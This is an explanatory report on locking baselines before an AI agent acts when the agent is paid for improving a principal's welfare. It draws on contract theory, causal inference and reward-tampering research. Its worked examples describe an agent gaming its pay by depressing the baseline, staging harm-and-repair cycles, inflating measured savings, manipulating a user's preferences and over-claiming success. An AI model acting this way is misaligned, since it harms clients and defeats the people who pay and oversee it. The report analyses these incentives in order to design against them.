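# Fixing the baseline before an AI agent acts: pre-registered forecasts and synthetic controls

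## What does it mean to fix a baseline before an AI agent acts?

A baseline is an estimate of how something would have gone without a particular intervention. Governments that fund job-training schemes need baselines, as do buyers of forest carbon credits and grid operators who pay factories to use less electricity at peak hours. Each pays for the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which has to be estimated. People also need a baseline when they hire an AI agent (a software system that takes actions on a person's behalf without asking at every step) and pay it according to how much better off they become. Fixing the baseline before the agent acts means committing to the estimate, or to the formula that will later produce it, on a recorded date, before the agent has had a chance to influence it.

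Suppose an agent is rewarded for the gap between how a person fares and an estimate of how they would have fared without it. The agent can widen that gap by helping the person or by lowering the estimate. Fixing the estimate before the agent acts is meant to prevent the second.

### The payment rule and an example

The principal is the person or group whom the agent serves and whose welfare sets its pay. The welfare measure, W, is whatever observed quantity the parties take as showing how well the principal is doing, such as money saved or days without pain. The no-agent outcome is the value W would have had if the agent had not acted, and the baseline, B, is the estimate of that value against which the agent earns its pay. If k is the payment share, the fraction of the improvement that goes to the agent, the rule is

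pay = k(W − B)

Suppose an AI financial assistant is paid a share k = 0.2 of a client's monthly saving above baseline, for 12 months. The client saved an average of $200 a month before the assistant started and would have continued to save $200 without it. If the assistant adds $50 a month, W is $250. With an accurate baseline, B is $200 and the assistant earns 0.2 × $50 = $10 a month, or $120 over the year.

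If B falls to $170 and nothing else changes, the assistant's pay rises to $16 a month, or $192 a year, but the client is no richer. Lowering the baseline by a dollar raises the assistant's pay as much as a dollar of real saving does, and it may be much easier to do. Dropping the baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because 20% of everything the client saves would be $50 a month, and $40 of that would pay for saving the client was already doing.

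Without the subtraction of B, the rule is what economists call a linear contract, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, define as one that transfers a fixed fraction of the principal's reward to the agent. Their standard model also requires that payments never fall below zero. The rule k(W − B) can break that requirement, because it yields minus $10 in a month when the client saves only $150. The parties have to settle beforehand what happens then. If the assistant simply gets nothing that month, it can earn more by making the client's saving less steady. Saving that alternates between $150 and $350 still averages $250, but the assistant's pay alternates between $0 and $30 and averages $15, compared with $10 if the client saved $250 every month.

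### Why the no-agent outcome has to be estimated

Nobody can look up what the client would have saved alone, because the client had help. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Each unit (a person, a school, a plot of land) has two potential responses, one with the treatment and one without it, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. An observer can see only one of the two, and better record-keeping does not help because the other response never happened.

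Holland described two ways around the problem. The first, which he called the scientific solution, assumes that things stay the same. For example, a technician who has studied a piece of laboratory equipment takes yesterday's untreated reading as what today's would be without treatment. Using the client's past $200 as the baseline also assumes this, but it is a much stronger assumption for a household than for a voltmeter. The second, the statistical solution, estimates an average effect across a population by comparing units that received the treatment with units that did not. Comparing a hundred clients who have the assistant with a hundred who don't can show what it adds on average, provided that the two groups are comparable, but not what it added for one particular client. Holland stressed that both solutions rest on assumptions that the data usually cannot test.

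His framework also distinguishes variables measured before the treatment begins, which the treatment cannot affect, from those measured afterwards, which it might. An estimate of the no-agent outcome can use either kind, and the distinction matters a great deal for pay.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version of the no-agent outcome. It starts from the usual mathematical model of an agent's environment, in which each available action has its own table of probabilities for what happens next, and adds a table for the case where no agent is deployed. Running the environment forward under that table gives an expected value, called the "baseline value", which the paper uses as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. In this report's terms, the baseline value corresponds to the expected no-agent outcome, not to B,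 which is somebody's estimate of that outcome and can be wrong or rigged.

"No agent" is slightly ambiguous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe in a footnote that a world where nobody deployed the agent differs from one where the agent is present but does nothing, because its presence alone can have an influence. For example, a client who knows that an assistant is watching the account may spend more carefully before the assistant has done anything. The contract needs to settle before the start whether the assistant earns 20% of the resulting savings.

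### Three kinds of baseline

A lock is a dated commitment to a baseline, or to the formula for it, that nobody can later change without detection. Baselines differ in what data they can use from after the agent starts.

In a fixed forecast, the parties set every number when they lock the baseline (say, $200 for each of the next 12 months), and no later data is used. A fixed formula uses later data, but only through a rule that the parties set at the lock. The main example is a synthetic control, a weighted average of comparable people or places without the agent. A rolling baseline is updated with the principal's own recent outcomes while the agent is at work.

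A rolling baseline adjusts to changes in the client's life, but it also absorbs the agent's results. Suppose B is the average of the client's previous three months. In the first month B is $200 and the assistant earns its $10. In the second month, one of the three months averaged already includes the extra $50, so B rises to about $217 and pay falls to $6.67. Pay falls to $3.33 in the third month and is zero from the fourth month on. The assistant adds $50 every month for a year but collects only $20, instead of the $120 it would earn with a fixed baseline. Steady good work is close to the worst strategy under this rule, so the assistant has a reason to look for others.

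### Where the idea comes from

AI researchers first argued about baselines over a different problem, side effects. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody thought to include vases in its reward. One remedy is to penalize the agent for disturbing the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split this penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. They compared baselines in small grid worlds with a simple learning agent.

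The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline goes wrong wherever the world changes by itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized for that. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

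Inaction from the start compares the current world with one in which the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt. After it lifts the vase off and collects the reward, it has an incentive to put the vase back (a behavior called offsetting), because the vase breaks in the inaction world and the agent is penalized for any difference from that world.

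Stepwise inaction, the third option, compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. The agent is penalised once for each change, so it has no later penalty to avoid by offsetting that change. This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues partly fixed this by comparing projected futures as well as present states. The forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) shows a remaining problem with the example of a car that accelerates towards a crossing. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, running the red light is the default, so the agent gains nothing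 by braking.

The question still seems unsettled. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is unsafe when the agent is driving on a motorway, and that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the front door after leaving the house, so neither inaction baseline gives the right result. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest tolerating offsetting over short periods, because reversing old changes can hurt people who have since relied on them in making decisions. Stepwise inaction is still used, however. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the usual reason that it penalises no action twice.

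Only some of this applies to paying an agent for beating a baseline. A side-effect penalty pushes the agent back towards the baseline, while the payment rule rewards it for getting as far above the baseline as possible. A paid assistant therefore has no reason to offset, since undoing the client's gains would cut its own income. The problem with using the starting state as the baseline does carry over, in another form. If the client gets a raise and saves $100 a month more, an assistant paid against the old figure earns an extra $20 a month for a change it didn't cause. Stepwise inaction also resembles the rolling baseline, because in both cases the agent's earlier actions help determine what it is compared with. In side-effects research, this mostly means that the penalty misses delayed harm. When pay depends on the baseline, the agent could earn more by manipulating it. This last point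 is an inference from the structure of the two problems, not a finding from any experiment with paid agents.

The locked baseline also draws on two practices from outside AI, the estimation of potential outcomes and pre-registration. The idea of two potential outcomes goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 thesis on randomised experiments. Donald Rubin extended it from the 1970s to studies without randomisation, and evaluators of public programmes have since used it to estimate what would have happened without a programme. Pre-registration came from medicine and later psychology. Researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated public registry before they see the results, so that they cannot pick the most favourable analysis afterwards without anyone noticing. A locked baseline takes its estimate from evaluation and its dated commitment from pre-registration.

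### Paying AI agents by outcome in 2026

Almost nobody pays an AI agent this way yet. Dütting and colleagues write that large language models are usually priced per token (a word fragment that the model processes) or by subscription, and that performance-based contracts could replace this pricing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) report in *Teaming Up with AI* that several prominent providers now promote outcome-based pricing, and that Amazon's guidance to its business customers suggests pricing a recruiting agent with one fee per candidate successfully screened and another per hire. They also say token billing may stay dominant.

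The research is mostly about stopping providers from cheating on quality. A provider can silently route a customer's request to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the answer. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), the principal commits to rules for inspection and payment before the interaction begins. This fixes the payment rule in advance, but not an estimate of what would happen without the agent. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how such contracts fail when customers can leave at any time. If the customer pays per success and stops at the first one, a provider may profit more from using the cheaper model. In the paper's benchmark data, the more expensive of two models succeeded 1.22 times as often and cost about 3.4 times as much.

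*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates a switch from token billing to outcome-based payment with liability for damage. In one scenario, the switch cuts defective deliveries from 61.3 to 2.9 and turns the firm's weekly loss into a small profit, but it also cuts correct deliveries by about half, from 38.3 to 19.4. The comparison applies different contracts to work that already existed, so it cannot show how anyone would behave under the new terms.

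It is also unclear whether the agent or the company that sells it responds to the money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen model AI agents as maximisers of monetary utility and admit that this conflates the agents, to some extent, with the companies that sell them. Their preliminary evidence is a drop in a coding agent's quality after its maker changed its effort settings, which fits the company reading better because people at the firm made that choice. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) insists that pay counts as an incentive only if it enters into the agent's decisions. In 240 runs with two language models, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, whereas a policy that changed the resources the agent could use raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su has not tested the scheme in a live product. So "the agent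 gains by lowering the baseline" can mean that a company profits from an agent that does so, or that a training process feeds the payment back as reward and the agent learns to do so, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

These schemes pay for the level of an outcome, such as a hire or a passing answer. That is often reasonable, because an agent that never ran would have written no answers, so the outcome without it is zero. Welfare is different because it doesn't start at zero. The principal was already saving $200 a month before the agent acted. For that case, the evidence on locked baselines comes mainly from electricity markets, carbon credits and research registries, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference.

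### When a baseline can move

The data can still change before the baseline is locked. Every baseline depends on records from an earlier period, called the reference window. If the assistant is already running on a free trial during those months and lets the client's saving fall to $170, the locked baseline will be $170. The data can also shift without anyone cheating. A client who hears in March that an assistant is coming in June may put off saving until then, which is called an anticipation effect.

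When the baseline is fixed, someone has to choose the time window, the model and the comparison group, and honest choices can lead to different pay for the assistant. If the client averaged $200 over the past year but $180 over the past quarter, using the quarter earns the assistant an extra $4 a month. An assistant that advises on these choices or supplies the forecast therefore has a financial interest in where the baseline is set.

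After the lock, whether the assistant can still change the baseline depends on the kind of baseline. It can change a rolling baseline all year, because each month's saving feeds into later months' baselines. With a fixed formula, the assistant can't change the rule but may be able to change its inputs. If copies of the same assistant advise people in the comparison group, those people's savings change and B changes with them, which is contamination. A fixed forecast can change only if someone alters the record or the parties agree to reopen it. Even then, the assistant can still affect W. For example, shifting the client's grocery bills onto a credit card raises measured saving at once, and no commitment about B will reveal this.

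## What does a locked baseline take away from the agent's incentives?

Once the parties have locked the baseline, the assistant can no longer raise its pay by pushing the baseline down. The proof takes one line. Over n months the assistant earns

total pay = k(W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) − k(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

With a fixed forecast, the parties write down every B before the start, so the second term is a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which course of action is best, so whatever maximises the assistant's total pay also maximises the client's total saving.

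The monthly baselines don't have to be equal or accurate. The forecast can dip every December, as long as the parties include the dip before the lock. If the client would have saved $200 a month anyway and the forecast is $170, the assistant collects an undeserved $72 over the year, but each further dollar of saving still earns it 20 cents. If the forecast is $230 instead, the assistant starts every month $6 down, and its provider may prefer to cancel. So the result holds for an assistant that has taken the job and stays in it. A provider that can turn clients away after seeing their baselines has a reason to keep the ones whose baselines are too low.

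### Harming the client and repairing the harm

Suppose the client saved $200 in the month before the contract, and then saves $200, $100 and $200 over the next three months. Savings fall in the second month because the assistant lets some unwanted subscriptions renew, and recover in the third because it cancels them. The table shows the assistant's pay at k = 0.2 under a locked baseline of $200 and under a rolling baseline equal to the previous month's saving. A floor is a rule that pay never falls below zero.

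| Month | Client saves | Locked at $200 | Locked, with floor | Last month's saving | Last month's saving, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | −$20 | $0 | −$20 | $0 |
| 3 | $200 | $0 | $0 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Total | $500 | −$20 | $0 | $0 | +$20 |

Under the locked baseline, the assistant loses $20 for the harm, or 20% of the client's $100 loss. It never gets the $20 back, because a return to $200 only restores the baseline.

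With last month's saving as the baseline, the payments telescope. Each month's saving enters once with a plus sign and then again, with a minus sign, as the next month's baseline, so nearly everything cancels:

k(W₁ − W₀) + k(W₂ − W₁) + … + k(Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁) = k(Wₙ − W₀)

The assistant's total pay depends only on the starting and final figures. The harm-and-repair cycle therefore neither earns nor costs the assistant anything, but it leaves the client $100 poorer. The rule also rewards good work poorly, since an assistant that raises saving by $50 and keeps it there for a year earns $10 only once. The three-month average described earlier has the same defect, but it takes effect more slowly. A dollar saved in March earns the assistant 20 cents, then costs it about 6.7 cents in each of the next three months.

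With a floor, the assistant is no longer indifferent. It avoids the −$20 and keeps the +$20, and it can do this repeatedly. If it alternates between $100 and $200 for a year, it earns $120, as much as it would earn under an accurate locked baseline by adding $50 every month. The client, meanwhile, saves $600 less than they would have without an assistant.

### What a floor costs when the baseline is locked

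A floor does less damage to a locked baseline, but it still causes problems. The first, shown in the table, is that the floor removes the $20 penalty for the bad month, so the assistant no longer has any stake in how far saving falls below $200.

The second problem is luck. Suppose the assistant has no effect at all and the client's saving varies around an accurate baseline, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is $50. Without a floor, the good and bad months cancel on average. With a floor, the assistant keeps its share of the good months and pays nothing for the bad ones, so its expected pay is

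kσ/√(2π) = 0.2 × $50 × 0.399 ≈ $4 a month

That is about $48 a year for doing nothing. A floor also rewards the assistant for making savings less steady, and here its expected pay rises in proportion to σ. If it puts the client's money into something that loses $30 a month on average but raises the standard deviation to $150, its expected pay still rises from $4 to about $9.20 a month. Su lists a version of this among the failures to expect from an incentive scheme: a bonus that is too large relative to guaranteed pay leads the agent to take high-variance actions.

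Settling once a year helps because losses in February then count against gains in March. If the monthly errors are independent, a floor on the yearly total is worth about $14 to an idle assistant instead of $48. An assistant that is far behind by October still has little to lose from a gamble in November. Dropping the floor would restore the clean result, but the provider would have to be willing to pay the client after a bad year.

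### The same result as a diagram

The arithmetic relies on a payment rule that is linear in W and B. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general way to see which variables an agent has a reason to control. It draws the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility, and everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

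An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is useful to it as a means to utility. To test for this, take an agent that already follows an optimal policy, and imagine that it could make a decision d that affected X alone, with everything else left as it was. If this would change the agent's expected utility, and the same is true for every optimal policy, the incentive exists. In symbols, the condition is

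E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take as given what the agent can observe when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram can produce such an incentive on X only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Where such a chain exists, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive, though not every choice will.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a recommender system that selects posts to maximise clicks. Posts change the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift opinions, for example towards stronger emotions that make clicking easier to predict. They remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

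Locking a baseline has much the same effect on the assistant's pay. Under a rolling baseline, the assistant's action affects this month's saving, which affects next month's baseline and therefore next month's pay. A fixed forecast depends only on the reference window, which is already over. Because no causal chain runs from the action to the baseline, the theorem rules out an instrumental control incentive on the baseline, whatever the size of k or the shape of the payment rule. The action still affects pay through the saving, as it should.

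This version of the result holds only if the diagram's arrows are correct. If the assistant was active during the reference window, or can affect donors in a synthetic control, the causal chain missing from the diagram does exist. The theorem also covers only a single decision, so for a year-long contract, that decision has to be the assistant's whole policy for the year. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

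### Other ways of cutting the path

Locking a number is a blunt method, and researchers have studied how much an agent can safely learn about its objective while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that must find out which reward function is right, for instance by asking a person. A learning process is riggable if the agent's behavior can shift, on average, what the process will conclude, and uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the agent's behavior cannot alter. With a riggable process, an agent may even choose actions that are certain to lose reward under every candidate reward function, to push the learning in a favorable direction. In the harm-and-repair cycle, the assistant similarly lets the client's saving drop to get an easier baseline.

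A process can also fall between these two, so that the agent can't shift it on average but can still manipulate it, for example by inverting its conclusions. Suppose that chance alone decides whether the client's saving is $250 or $150 in a given month, and that an honest baseline would match it, at $250 in good months and $150 in bad ones. The assistant then earns nothing, as it should. Now suppose it can swap the two baselines. The average baseline is still $200, but the assistant earns $20 in a good month and loses $20 in a bad one. Without a floor, these cancel out. With a floor, the assistant earns an average of $10 a month without adding to the client's saving. So if the payment is linear in B, it is enough that the assistant can't move the baseline's average, but a payment with a floor requires the stricter condition.

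A fixed forecast easily meets the stricter condition because it isn't updated after the lock. Armstrong and colleagues warn that uninfluenceable processes require people to define a great deal rigorously in advance. If the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent". Similarly, whoever writes the client's contract has to decide which accounts to include and whether a pension contribution counts as saving.

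*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves the environment as it is and removes from the agent's objective the causal path that runs from action to reward through "delicate state". Delicate state is a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The designer picks a default action, and training scores each candidate action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state were whatever it would have been under the default action. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, because the score ignores any change the agent makes to that state.

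If the delicate state is the baseline and the default action is doing nothing, this objective pays the assistant against the no-agent outcome, which is what last month's saving would have been without the assistant. A locked forecast can therefore stand in for a path-specific objective, using an advance guess in place of that unobservable outcome. Applying the objective to pay is an inference. The guess is hard to avoid because Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so someone has to supply a model.

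They also say that an agent with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect, so their method is safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. Side effects are unlikely to harm a figure in a dated registry, but they might harm the client's peace of mind.

### What the agent can still gain from

With a constant baseline, the agent still maximises measured W and has the usual faults of an agent that does so. It can interfere with the measurement, as in the earlier example of moving grocery bills to a credit card. It also has no reason to protect anything that W leaves out. Cancelling a $40-a-month dental plan earns the assistant $8 a month, and the formula doesn't count any toothache that results. W also leaves out anything that happens after the contract ends, so pushing a $300 car repair from month 12 into month 13 earns the assistant $60.

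In Su's simulation, when an agent received a bonus for each success it claimed and nobody checked, its true success rate stayed at about 55%, but the net value to the principal fell from 5,269 units to −3,166. The simulator assumes that agents over-claim, so this shows how much value is lost by rewarding false claims, not how often a real agent would make them. Su also derives a limit on cheating when each claim goes through several independent checks and getting caught is unprofitable. The share of false claims can't exceed the product of the checks' failure rates, so two checks that each catch 70% of false claims leave at most 9%. The hard part is making the checks independent. For example, if both checks rely on statements from the client's bank, neither would show a credit card from another bank.

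When W is the client's own judgment, such as a monthly rating of how well life is going, the assistant can also raise W by changing the client's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this influence against a baseline of how the person's preferences would have developed under an inaction policy, in which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution of preferences over time than the inaction policy would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

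In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will always choose exposure if it looks more than two steps ahead. A locked baseline would not prevent this, because it fixes the comparison while Bob's ratings still rise.

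Carroll and colleagues show that locking the client's standards as well, and judging everything by the preferences the client had at the start, creates its own problems. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. An initial ambition can also lead a person into a life they hate. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

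They compare eight possible objectives, including one that accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to inaction. Each of the eight either leaves some incentive for undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Fixing the standard behind W is therefore much more doubtful than fixing B. It is also less pressing for measures like saving or hospital days, which don't depend on the client's opinion.

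### Do AI agents respond to pay at all?

Everything so far assumes an agent that acts to increase its pay. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this describes AI. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", which need not be money. Pay-for-performance works on people because they are self-interested, and Kolt argues that it doesn't readily transfer to agents that aren't. He adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus can't fix. Building self-interest into them might create the conflict of interest that the payment was supposed to manage.

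The experiments on prompts mostly support him. In Su's 240 runs, the persuasive version of the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success, though Su acknowledges that no model was actually paid. With the smaller model and a fixed budget, success fell from 90% to 87%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 240 runs, because the p-value comes from 60 pairs of runs and three of the four families of tasks were so easy that a better-motivated model had almost no room to improve. In the other 120 runs, every answer was correct with or without the bonus message.

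Other experiments have found similar results. *Artificial Effort* (2026) finds only a small and statistically insignificant effect of monetary wording across models and tasks, and argues that a language model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. That argument seems too strong for an agent that can decide how many steps to take or how long to check its work. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separates incentives that a prompt merely states from incentives built into the task, such as a penalty subtracted from the model's payoff. The stated incentives appeared to have no effect, and the paper concludes that shaping behavior requires changing the reward signal or the structure of the task. In at least one exception, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mentioning money slightly but significantly lowered the performance of Mistral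 7B, a small model, from 5.11 to 5.01 on the paper's scale. The wording can therefore matter, but this result gives no reason to expect it to motivate a model as a wage motivates a person.

These experiments test whether telling a model about money makes it try harder. A payment rule can also act through training or through the company that sells the agent, even if the model is never told about the money.

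Everitt and colleagues developed their diagrams to predict the behavior of systems trained to optimise an objective. If the payments serve as the reward signal in training, Kolt's objection describes how the incentive works, because the company has programmed the agent to maximise k(W − B). The agent would learn the harm-and-repair cycle only if training counted rewards over more than one month, since the cycle earns nothing in the month of the harm and $20 in the next. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that an agent can't discover influence that takes longer than its training horizon, but they also show that short horizons leave other kinds of influence in place. Monthly household savings are slow and noisy training data, and none of these papers reports training an agent on such payments.

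The provider is the simpler route. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen defend their money-maximising model of AI agents partly by arguing that providers are typically for-profit companies, which maximise what they charge minus their costs. A provider chooses the model, the instructions and the computing budget. If it tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it can end up with one that depresses baselines, even if nobody at the company intended this.

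This also answers part of Kolt's point about competence. A bonus can't make a weak model better at scheduling, but it can give the provider a reason to use a stronger one, and a change of that sort did improve results in Su's experiment. That incentive may be too weak, though, because the same change cut the value delivered per unit of cost from 6.64 to 1.62. A provider with a 20% share will spend at most 20 cents to save the client another dollar, so it will pass up many improvements that the client would have paid for.

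The case for the provider route is still an economic argument, since nobody has field-tested a baseline-adjusted contract. But it requires only that the company respond to revenue, which is much less than the other routes require. For contracts signed now, a lock probably changes the company's incentives, and affects the agent's only through the company's choices.

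## How can a forecast made in advance serve as the baseline, and how is it checked?

A fixed forecast predicts what the client would save over the coming year without the assistant. The parties first choose what to predict and for how long, for example net transfers into the client's savings and pension accounts in each of the next 12 months. They then choose the records to predict from, make the forecast by fitting a model or asking people who know such households, and publish it before the assistant starts.

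The forecaster should publish a whole probability distribution, so that both sides can see from its spread how much of the assistant's pay will be luck. The contract must then specify which point of the distribution serves as B. Suppose the client saves $220 in 11 months of the year and overspends by $20 in the month when the car needs repairs. The mean is $200 and the median is $220. If B is the median, an assistant that does nothing loses an average of $4 a month. Under a linear payment rule without a floor, an idle assistant's expected pay is zero only if B is the mean.

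### A statistical forecast, step by step

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, describe a method that they developed at Google to measure how much traffic an advertising campaign adds to a website. It treats each observation as the sum of several hidden parts, which change over time:

yₜ = Zₜᵀαₜ + εₜ

αₜ₊₁ = Tₜαₜ + Rₜηₜ

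In the savings example, yₜ is what the client saves in month t. The hidden state αₜ lists quantities such as the underlying level of saving, its slope and the current seasonal effect, and Zₜ determines how they add up to the month's figure. The noise εₜ affects one month only, as a parking fine would. The second equation carries the state forward to the next month and adds shocks ηₜ that persist, as a rent increase would.

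The forecaster builds the state from standard components. A trend component lets the level and the slope drift. A seasonal component makes the monthly effects add up to roughly zero over a year, so higher figures in other months offset a dip in December. A regression component adds other series that have moved with the client's saving, such as the savings of similar households. If there are many candidate series, a "spike-and-slab" prior gives each one some probability of having no influence (the spike) and spreads the rest over a wide range of possible influences (the slab). This makes the model less likely to rely on a series that has matched the client's saving only by coincidence.

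A computer then draws thousands of combinations of parameters and hidden states that fit the reference window, and simulates 12 months forward from each. Together, these simulations are the forecast. Because each one covers the full 12 months, they also show how the yearly total might vary, which 12 separate monthly forecasts would not.

Brodersen and colleagues feed the model the control series from before and during the campaign, so their version is a fixed formula. For a fixed forecast, the forecaster has to leave those series out or predict them too, and the uncertainty grows faster. Suppose monthly noise has a standard deviation of $40, the level drifts by $10 a month, and the forecaster knows the level at the lock. The forecast error then has a standard deviation of about $41 in the first month and $53 in the twelfth. If the slope also drifts, by $3 a month, the twelfth-month figure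 rises to $86. Brodersen and colleagues warn that a freely drifting slope can give implausibly wide intervals over long periods, and they offer a version whose slope tends to return to a long-run average.

### Why a bad forecast can go unnoticed

Before the lock, the forecaster can test the method on past data by pretending the assistant started a year ago, forecasting the months since then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. This can expose a poor method, but not a forecaster who uses a good method, gets $200 and publishes $170. If the client then saves $250 with the assistant, the assistant may have added $50 to a baseline of $200 or $80 to a baseline of $170, and later results won't show which. The false figure is worth $72 a year to the assistant's provider, who can share that money with the forecaster. A wrong figure published through carelessness would be just as hard to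 detect.

Employers can pay weather forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. In a common version, the penalty is proportional to the square of the error. This works because everyone finds out whether it rained. A forecast of the no-agent outcome can't be scored this way once the assistant starts, because that outcome never happens.

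### Withholding the assistant by lot

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each available action before a decision maker picks one. Only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

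Chen, Kash and colleagues give the remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the expert's score by the chance of the action that was chosen. If that action had a 10% chance, the score is multiplied by ten. An action's chance of being chosen therefore doesn't affect the expert's expected score, so the expert can't gain by steering the decision. They also prove that strict incentives for honesty in a decision market require every action to have a nonzero chance.

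After the forecast for each client is locked, the parties draw lots to decide whether that client goes without the assistant, which happens with a known probability p. The clients who go without it form a randomised holdout, and their savings are the no-agent outcomes that the forecasts were meant to predict. The draw has to come after the lock, or the forecaster could forecast honestly for the held-out clients and bias the forecasts for the rest. It also has to cover the whole year instead of scattered months, because a subscription that the assistant cancelled in March would still be cancelled if the client went without the assistant in April.

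Suppose the forecaster receives a fixed fee minus a penalty of 10 cents times the square of the dollar error in its forecast of a client's average monthly saving over the year. If the errors in honest forecasts average zero and have a standard deviation of $20, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20² = $40. Publishing $170 when the honest forecast is $200 raises the expected penalty to 0.1 × (20² + 30²) = $130. The lie costs the forecaster an expected $90 if the outcome is always observed, but only $9 if it is observed for one client in ten. Dividing the penalty by the probability that the outcome is observed restores the expected cost to $90.

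| Chance of withholding, p | Expected cost of the lie, no weighting | Expected cost of the lie, weighted by 1/p | Average weighted penalty when an honest forecast is scored | Standard deviation of the honest forecaster's weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $90 | $40 | $57 |
| 0.5 | $45 | $90 | $80 | $89 |
| 0.1 | $9 | $90 | $400 | $215 |
| 0.01 | $0.90 | $90 | $4,000 | $692 |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors. With the weighting, an honest forecaster expects to lose $40 per client in every row. At p = 0.01, however, the forecaster pays nothing for 99 clients in 100 and an average of $4,000 for the remaining one. The variance of the penalty per client is 4,800/p − 1,600, which is roughly proportional to 1/p. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit as the probability of some action approaches zero. Pooling clients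 reduces the variation in the average penalty. With 1,000 clients and p = 0.1, its standard deviation is only about $7 per client if the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be in a recession.

If p is set beforehand and the forecast cannot change it, an honest forecast minimises the unweighted penalty too, and weighting only stops the expected penalty from shrinking when p is small. Weighting becomes essential when the forecast influences p. Suppose the contract withholds the assistant from half the clients whose forecast is $190 or more, on the grounds that they need it less, but from only a tenth of the others. Without weighting, an honest forecast of $200 has an expected penalty of $20, while a false one of $189 has an expected penalty of about $5, because it will probably never be scored. With weighting, the expected penalties are $40 and $52, so the honest forecast has the lower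 one.

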